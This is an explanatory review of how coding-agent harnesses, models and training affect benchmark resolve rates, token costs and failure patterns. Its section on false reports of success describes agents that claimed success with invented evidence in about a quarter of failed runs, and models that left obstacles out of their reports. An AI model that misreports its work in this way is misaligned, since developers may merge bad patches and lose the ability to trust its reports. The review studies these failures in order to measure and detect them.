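expected score = model's average + harness's average − overall average

Qwen3.8-27B averages 52.8, Goose averages 62.5 and the overall average is 65.0, so the expected score for the pair is 50.3. The actual score is 25.9, about 24 points lower. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the result depends on the particular pairing and can't be predicted from either average.

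Models with higher scores generally varied less between harnesses. But the share of tasks on which a model met every requirement was more sensitive to the harness, varying by 9.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.5 points for GLM-5.3. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

### A harness swap compared with a rerun

Liu and Han measured how much of the variation was due to chance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model in at least one of these harnesses without changing anything. If the harness matters, changing it should alter more outcomes than a rerun does.

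The main test used the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that human annotators had expected to take a developer at least an hour. The table shows how many of them each agent resolved, with reruns after the first result:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | 17, 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
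| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

No harness is consistently ahead. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent resolved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but in the rerun all three harnesses each resolved 24 tasks.

Liu and Han then counted the tasks that an agent resolved in one run and failed in another. Swapping the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, or about six tasks, the same as a rerun. Changing the model while keeping the harness changed 26%. The total number of resolved tasks changed less because newly resolved tasks partly offset newly failed ones.

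A harness could still be reliably better at certain tasks without solving more tasks overall. Liu and Han looked for this with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, only one of two harnesses solved a given task in each of two runs. The same harness solved it both times in five cases, and a different one did in seven, which is about what chance would produce. The agents also edited similar files. On a scale where 1 means that two attempts edited exactly the same files, the average was 0.80 when the same setup was rerun, 0.79 when the harness was changed and 0.74 when the model was changed.

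Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference, so four of the models also attempted the rest of SWE-bench Verified. Eight of the 12 pairwise comparisons of harnesses ruled out a difference of more than five points. Claude Code sends far more text at each step than mini-SWE-agent, but scored only 0.2 points higher on average (90% range −0.9 to +1.2).

Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, was most likely to have an advantage with Claude Opus 5.5. On 391 tasks, the model resolved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. Claude Code's lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to four points, and it disappeared on the 45 hard tasks. Running each agent only once could easily give a misleading result by chance. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the rerun, it scored 3.4 points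 lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a difference that would have passed an ordinary test of statistical significance.

The same model also attempted 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 questions about financial data. The harnesses scored within two points of one another on the spreadsheet tasks. On the data questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### Pairings that do better or worse

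Liu and Han found that the harness sometimes had a large effect, but this depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but the gap was under two points on the other tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was well behind both other harnesses on the larger set. This gap coincided with replies being cut off at the length limit.

On 34 tasks, OpenCode's attempt ended when a reply was cut off. It failed 33 of them, usually before the model had changed any file. Claude Code had replies cut off in 52 attempts, but it usually prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended with a cut-off.

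Two repairs helped less than one might expect, and both gains could be due to chance. Raising OpenCode's length limit on the affected tasks increased its successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. In a separate test, adding Claude Code's request to continue raised the success rate from 58.5% to 63.4%. The cut-offs probably explain part of the gap, but it is unclear from these experiments how much.

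In cases like these, a fault in the connection between model and harness stops the model from finishing its work. Lewis's experiment with a very small context window was similar, because the ordinary harness stopped when the window was full. A harness that avoids such a failure can do much better than one that doesn't, but once both avoid it, further improvements seem to matter much less.

### What the harness does to the bill

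Harnesses with similar resolve rates can have very different costs. Three quantities explain most of the difference: the *preamble* of system prompt and tool definitions, the history that the harness keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. These are the figures for GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard tasks:

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, in tokens | 16,600 | 800 | 7,000 |
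| Median growth in input per step | 937 | 648 | 681 |
| Average steps per task | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Average input tokens per step | 75,300 | 45,900 | 35,000 |
| Cost per task, in yuan | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took a similar number of steps, so most of the difference between them comes from the amount of input at each step. Claude Code has the larger preamble. It also apparently keeps the model's reasoning in the history, though Liu and Han inferred this from token counts because the provider does not report reasoning separately. OpenCode was cheapest mainly because the model took fewer steps.

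Over two runs, a resolved task cost 3.15 times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Claude Code resolved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The ranking of the harnesses changes with the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. The history grew with every step, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the smallest preamble. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest on the hard tasks.

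Newer versions of a harness can also cost more without resolving more tasks. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, which resolved 34 of the 45 hard tasks at an average of $0.73 per attempt. The current release resolved 35 or 36 at $1.51 to $1.83. Much of the saving comes from the older release not turning on extended reasoning by default. Liu and Han also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, which found no significant improvement across 35 consecutive releases of one harness with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled.

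### Three harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different tasks and models. They ran three open models on all 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another open-source harness:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

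Across all 5,778 attempts, the task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the remaining 65% was variation between attempts at the same task.

Averaged over the three models, OpenCode resolved 95.2% of tasks, mini-SWE-agent 94.3% and Pi 92.2%. The three-point gap between the best and worst harness accounts for only 0.3% of the variance because individual successes and failures vary far more than averages do, but it can still matter to a buyer. Liu and Han cite a vendor that advertises its harness on the basis of a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code.

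The model's share is also low because the test included only three models, all of which resolved most tasks. Including a much weaker model would have raised that share. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a wider range of models, scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that, in the settings tested on that benchmark, a lean harness was as accurate as others and cost less.

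Most of the harness effect in Dan and colleagues' test came from Inkling, which did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in Pi. Kimi K3's token use varied more than its success rate. It used 1.3 million tokens per resolved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness.

Here too, a small mismatch with the benchmark caused some attempts to fail. Pi and OpenCode gave the agent a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript programs, than the grader used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the project for its own version and the grader then crashed. Dan and colleagues counted these attempts as failures.

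### A fortyfold difference in tokens?

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a much larger difference in token use. They ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands toolkit on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: resolved | Tokens per resolved task | MiniMax M2.5: resolved | Tokens per resolved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
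| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The resolve rates differ by at most eight points, or four tasks, but OpenCode appears to use about 40 times as many tokens as Goose. Vats and Golev conclude that the choice of harness has an overwhelming effect on cost.

But the count for Goose looks far too low. With Qwen, it averages about 13,500 tokens per task (including failed attempts) over 18 turns, or roughly 750 tokens a turn. That is less than mini-SWE-agent's preamble alone, and a harness normally resends its instructions and history every turn. Goose reports only a total, while the other two harnesses report input, output and cached tokens. Vats and Golev still consider the ratio reliable, but Goose's total probably leaves out most of the repeated input. OpenHands and OpenCode count tokens the same way, and OpenCode used 1.4 times as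 many as OpenHands with one model and 1.8 times as many with the other. These ratios are much closer to Liu and Han's results.

Such counting errors are easy to make. Arjmandi (2026) had to withdraw the cost figures in the first version of *Harness or Model?* because the software counted some cached tokens twice. Some programming interfaces include cached tokens in the input total, while others list them separately, and the software added them in both cases. It recorded 1,950 tokens for an input of 1,000, of which 900 came from the cache and 50 were newly stored there.

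### A test on private code

Arjmandi compared vendors' harnesses with deepagents, a harness that works with models from several companies. Of the 80 tasks in the main test, 61 came from the private code of Arjmandi's company and 19 were programming-contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a difference of −1.25 points (95% range −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents, a difference of +1.25 points (95% range −4.4 to +6.9). These ranges are wide enough that either harness could have a useful advantage with either model.

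Which harness works better for Opus may also depend on the type of task. Opus scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's harness on the company's repository tasks, but 23.7 points higher on the contest problems. These differences nearly cancelled out in the average because there were more than three times as many repository tasks. The pattern needs a new test, because Arjmandi chose this way of dividing the tasks after seeing the results and there were only 19 contest problems. GPT-5.5 solved all the contest problems in both harnesses.

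The harnesses differed more in speed. With Opus, deepagents reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts, compared with one for Anthropic's harness. Arjmandi graded whatever patch existed at the limit, and 11 of the 32 passed. The resolve rate therefore counts some runs as successes even though a user would still have been waiting for the agent to finish.

After the correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Opus ratio is still uncertain because 58 attempts left no usage record. It could be as low as 0.7 or as high as 2.3, depending on which harness the missing spending belongs to.

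### Training models inside the loop

Developers increasingly train models in the same kind of loop that people use them in. Guo and colleagues describe this as building planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the model itself. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task in a harness, and hidden tests check its final patch. If the patch passes, the attempt earns a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made. After many tasks, the model may learn to reproduce a bug before editing or to search again after a failed edit, even without being told to.

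Tests alone give little guidance because when every attempt at a task fails, they all earn the same reward, even if one needed only a single-line change to pass. Faulty tests can also penalize a correct patch, as they do in benchmarks. A learned grader can distinguish between attempts that earn the same reward from tests, and it doesn't need to run the code.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a grader on records of attempts in OpenHands. The grader is itself a language model, which reads the whole attempt and answers yes or no to whether it resolved the issue. Its score comes from the probabilities of those two answers:

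score = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

They then used it to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters inside OpenHands. The total reward was the grader's score, plus 1 if the patch passed the tests or minus 0.5 if the work was unfinished. A patch that failed the tests earned only the grader's score.

The model resolved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified when trained with tests as the only source of reward, and 54.8% when trained with both the tests and the grader. Training with the grader alone brought faster progress at first but a weaker final result, probably because some of the grader's judgments were wrong.

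A grader can choose well among finished patches and still be bad for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early graders that raised the resolve rate by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when used to pick the best of several attempts. But training went smoothly with one and became unstable and collapsed with the other. To choose a patch, a grader only has to rank a correct one first. In training, every score affects what the model learns, so the grader also has to separate good attempts from bad ones across the whole range of scores. Its scores should also be *calibrated*, so that about 90% of attempts scored 0.9 are correct, for example.

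### Models that learned one harness

Training in one harness can make a model depend on it. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four open models that other developers had trained further on records of coding agents at work. They also tested the models from which these had started. The table shows resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, with the starting models in italics above their descendants:

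| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-32B* | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| *Qwen3-30B-A3B* | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model was trained on records from OpenHands and scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego's score fell by 44 points in OpenCode because OpenCode could not parse most of its tool calls. Nex-N1 was trained on records in several formats, but it also did much worse in two of the harnesses.

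Despite these drops, SWE-Lego in OpenCode is the only case in the table where a trained model scored below its starting model. Nebius resolved 24 points more than its starting model in OpenHands but only 6 points more in mini-SWE-agent, so most of its improvement did not carry over.

Thangarajah and colleagues emphasize that the starting models' scores vary less between harnesses than the trained models' scores do. This is true in percentage points, but Qwen3-32B still scored 21 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenHands, a drop of nearly three quarters. The trained models' OpenHands scores came from their developers, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other tests themselves, so different settings may have enlarged some of the gaps.

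The researchers suspect that each harness teaches its own way of planning. Two of the trained models scored about two points higher in Claude Code and OpenCode when asked to write a plan first. Further training a model on 576 successful Claude Code attempts with written plans also improved its results in other harnesses.

### Does training explain the change since 2024?

SWE-agent's purpose-built commands helped GPT-4 Turbo considerably in 2024, but newer models often do as well with a plain shell. This may be because they were trained to search, edit and run code, so they need less help from the interface.

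The results from Thangarajah and colleagues partly support this. Both starting models scored lowest in mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell, and all four trained models scored higher there than their starting models. But training did not consistently make the models less dependent on the harness. SWE-Lego kept 71% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 28% for its starting model, while the Nebius model kept 41%, compared with 56% for its starting model.

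Training in one harness is therefore not enough to explain why Claude Opus 5.5 does about equally well in three. Broader training might explain it, but so might greater general ability. The small difference between harnesses is also not just a result of scores near 100%, because no harness was consistently best on the hard tasks either, and the weakest model resolved only about a quarter of those.

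Private reasoning may also be part of the explanation. Liu and Han turned it off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and ran the 45 hard tasks twice in each harness. The model's resolve rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode, though those rises could easily be chance. A model that reasons before each command may need less help from specialised tools, just as Fan and colleagues found that a weak model benefited from a written plan that stronger models didn't need. However, even in Claude Code, HY4-Preview resolved five fewer of the 45 tasks without reasoning, a drop that could also be chance.

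A direct test would compare one model before and after broad training in agent loops. Each version would run with SWE-agent's 2024 commands and with a plain shell, with private reasoning on and off in each case. If training is the main cause, the special commands' advantage over the plain shell should shrink after training even when reasoning is off.

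## Why do runs fail?

A resolve rate shows how often an agent fails but not why, so researchers label what the agent did at each step in the records that harnesses save. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 recorded runs and reports that agents with nearly equal scores can work in consistently different ways. Two agents that fail equally often may therefore need different improvements.

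### How researchers read a run

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examined 40 runs from each of three agents and split every step into a thought, an action and a result. It sorted the actions into eight types, such as searching, reproducing the bug and running tests. It also labelled about 14,000 neighbouring pairs of these parts, for example by whether an action carried out the thought before it.

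Mismatches between an agent's thought and its action were rare but more common in failed runs. They occurred in 1.0% of steps in OpenHands's successful runs and 3.5% in its failed ones, compared with 0% and 4.8% for AutoCodeRover. In one run of the third agent, RepairAgent, the model's thought was to refine a plausible fix, but its action proposed an empty one. The correct patch was available at step 6, but the run continued until step 38 because of this mismatch.

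Twelve of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained a mismatch, compared with one of its ten successful runs. But the failed runs were also longer, averaging 40 steps rather than 22, so they had more chances to contain one. If every step had a 1.4% chance of a mismatch, about 43% of 40-step runs and 27% of 22-step runs would contain at least one.

The early studies' main weakness is that they compared agents running on different models. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenHands running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-agent on Claude 4 Sonnet, and Prometheus on GPT-4o for one benchmark and Devstral Medium for another. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent solved 71 tasks that neither of the others did, compared with 17 for OpenHands and eight for Prometheus. The difference could just as well be due to Claude 4 Sonnet as to SWE-agent's design. Bouzenia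 and Pradel acknowledge that the agents they studied also used different models.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) separated the effects of the model and the harness, using 9,374 public runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Agents that shared Claude 4 Sonnet but had different harnesses got the same outcome on 85% to 88% of tasks. Agents that shared the SWE-agent harness but had different models did so on only 47% to 85%.

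Even a large dataset doesn't establish what causes success. For example, agents that waited longer before their first edit resolved more tasks. But Claude Opus 4.5, which waited about nine steps, is also a much stronger model than Claude 3 Opus, which edited immediately, so making the older model wait would not necessarily make it much better. Benchmark runs also omit the corrections that developers make during real work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) addresses this gap with 20,574 real sessions.

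### Are failed runs longer?

Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that failed runs were longer for all 19 of their agents. When they compared runs on the same task, however, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs.

An invented example shows how both can be true:

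| Agent | Easy task | Hard task | Very hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | solved in 20 steps | solved in 50 | failed after 70 |
| Hasty | solved in 15 steps | failed after 40 | failed after 55 |

Each agent takes longer when it fails, because it fails on harder tasks. But on the one task where the agents' results differ, the successful run is longer, which may simply be because stronger models take more steps. To find out whether a long run is a bad sign for a particular agent, researchers would need many runs of that agent on the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent on each task.

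Failed runs can also use far more resources than successful ones. *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) reports a more than fourfold difference, on average, for SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini. That agent resolved only five of 50 tasks, so the average for successes comes from five runs, probably on easy tasks. The pairing was also unusually wasteful, making 181 model calls per task compared with about 36 for Qwen3-32B in the same harness.

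*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long tasks, ranked runs by token use within each task. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed only slightly more often than the fifth that used the most (11.3% versus 8.3%). On one task the relationship was much stronger, with failed runs using a median of 19.5 million tokens and successful runs 2.2 million.

### Four common patterns

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how failures develop. It examines 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, using seven models from 2025 in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every run. The reviewers usually agreed, perhaps partly because both started from the same draft.

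**Working in the wrong place.** An agent can fail by missing a file that needs changing, as when it corrects the leap-year rule in `rules.py` but never opens `parse.py`. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' study, 19% to 28% of failed runs on SWE-bench Lite and 33% to 41% on Verified missed at least one file that the developers had changed. Most failed runs therefore did edit the right files. However, *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that localization was the main cause of failure for a small model trained that year.

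Stronger models can also work in the wrong folder. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, GPT-5 tried to move into a repository, but the command left it in the original folder and printed nothing. The model continued as if the command had worked and built a whole website there. The first error came 21 steps later, when git reported that the folder was not a repository.

Some runs fail because the agent repeats an action without learning anything new. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder and used `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. The shell returned an error because `sudo` was not installed. The model treated this as a permission problem and used `sudo` in three more commands, which gave the same error. One was `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`. The shell runs the second half of this line only if the first half succeeds, so the `sudo` error meant that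 the folder now existed. The model later created another folder in the wrong location.

This pattern was still common in the 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues. After the point where they saw no further chance of recovery, 15% of failed runs mainly repeated the same approach, and another 24% kept trying to fix the wrong problem. Together, these runs accounted for 68% of the steps wasted after that point. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) similarly found that agents went back to view and edit the same files much more often in expensive runs.

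**Some runs fail because the agent fixes only the symptom.** On some high-resolution screens, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting. Saving the figure stored the doubled value, so the value doubled again each time a user saved and reopened the figure, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers changed three lines so that the saved file kept the original value. The best agent in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study instead edited four files that handle the display, to prevent the doubling there.

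This was one of 12 tasks with a short, single-file fix that all 19 agents failed. The best agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten of the 12 tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the failures to poor judgement about which part of the program to change. But some of these tasks may have unfair tests, since OpenAI found many faults in the Verified tasks that models rarely solved. Newer models do better. Claude Opus 5.5 failed so few Verified tasks in Liu and Han's test that it must have solved at least 13 of the 55 tasks that all 19 agents failed, though it may have done so from memory.

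A run can fail because the agent stops after a weak check. In a task from SymPy, OpenHands misidentified the cause of a wrong answer in polynomial division. It wrote a patch and some tests, got the output it expected and finished, but the patch failed the benchmark's test.

In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues studied how five agents check their own work, using the same two models where they could. Tests that SWE-agent and Agentless wrote to reproduce a bug triggered it only 41% to 57% of the time. In 17% to 26% of the tasks that SWE-agent patched, the patch passed the agent's own test but failed the official ones. For Agentless, the figure was 4% to 5%.

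Better localization can improve the tests as well as the patch. When Ceka and colleagues told Agentless which code was probably at fault, the number of generated tests that reproduced the bug rose from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. They recommend writing and checking tests earlier in the run. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure whether more issues were resolved. Weak checks remain a problem in newer agents. Most of the failed Claude Code and Codex patches that Lin and colleagues examined had passed the agent's own tests.

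Runs often fail even though the model has the information it needs. Zhao and colleagues found this in 58% of failures, including 31% where the model acted on an unverified assumption and 15% where it neglected a stated requirement. In another 24%, the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

The mix of failures depends on the agent. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorted 1,100 failed runs into five types and found that both the number and the mix differed between models. Each harness's failure patterns recurred with two models, so Vats and Golev argue that harnesses also have characteristic ways of failing. OpenHands often accepted a wrong solution or ran out of turns. Their distinction between Goose and OpenCode is less convincing. They say Goose stops when stuck and OpenCode runs out of time, but the category they associate with stopping when stuck was the largest for both. OpenCode also had no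 turn limit, so a long run could only end in a timeout.

### False reports of success

A false report is a failure in itself, because a developer may merge a bad patch that an honest report would have led them to check. An agent can make a mistake and still report accurately, for example by saying that its patch passed a weak test. Zhao and colleagues found a worse problem in 26% of failed runs, where the agent claimed success and supported the claim with invented evidence. Unlike cheating that earns a passing score, the invented evidence did not change the benchmark result, but it could mislead a user.

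In 84% of these cases, the invention began at or after the point where the run could no longer succeed, so it was more often a response to failure than its cause.

About 308 of the failed runs contained invented evidence, and 610 runs succeeded. If all of these runs ended with a report of success, at least a third of those reports would be false, even without counting failed runs that reported success by mistake. The share should be lower for current models because they fail less often, even if the same fraction of their failed runs contains invented evidence.

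An agent can also mislead a user by leaving out a problem. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, in two of its tests. Adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Instructions are easy to add, but the model still decides what to report. Zhao and colleagues recommend independently verifying claims of success, especially late in a run.

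### Stopping early and getting a second opinion

In half of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the error that decided the outcome came by step 7, although the median failed run lasted 27 steps. Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after recovery became impossible. Stopping the others early could save a lot of money, but the researchers identified the decisive errors afterwards, when they knew how each run had ended. An error is a poor reason to stop a run in progress, since 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one.

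A step limit is the simplest method. In a study by Peng and colleagues, cited by Lin and colleagues, limiting turns cut costs by 24% to 68% with little effect on the number of tasks solved. But the limit must suit the agent. The small model in *SWE-smith* needed 40 or more steps for 31 of the tasks it solved, about 15%, so a limit of 40 could have stopped many of those runs before they succeeded.

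A second model can monitor a run. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. The monitor was right 82% of the time when it flagged a run, but it caught only 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs. Giving it the task's main requirements raised that share to 28.8%. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before recovery had become impossible.

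Early in successful runs, the monitor raised a false alarm 2% to 3% of the time. That seems low, but it matters more as agents improve. The table assumes one check per run, a detection rate of 28.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%:

| Runs that would fail, out of 1,000 | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 660 | 190 | 9 |
| 100 | 29 | 23 |
| 30 | 9 | 24 |

If an agent rarely fails, the monitor would stop more runs that were going to succeed than runs that were going to fail. *StopLoss* (2026), which trains agents to predict their own failure, warns that early stopping can lower the success rate unnoticed, so it reports both the savings and how many successful runs the method ends by mistake.

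A harness could instead pass the warning to the model and let the run continue. This might help, because 92% of successful runs responded to at least one sign of error while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed ones, but Zhao and colleagues did not test such warnings. There is better evidence for using tests from a separate agent, which raised resolve rates in ExecCritic when the tests were good.
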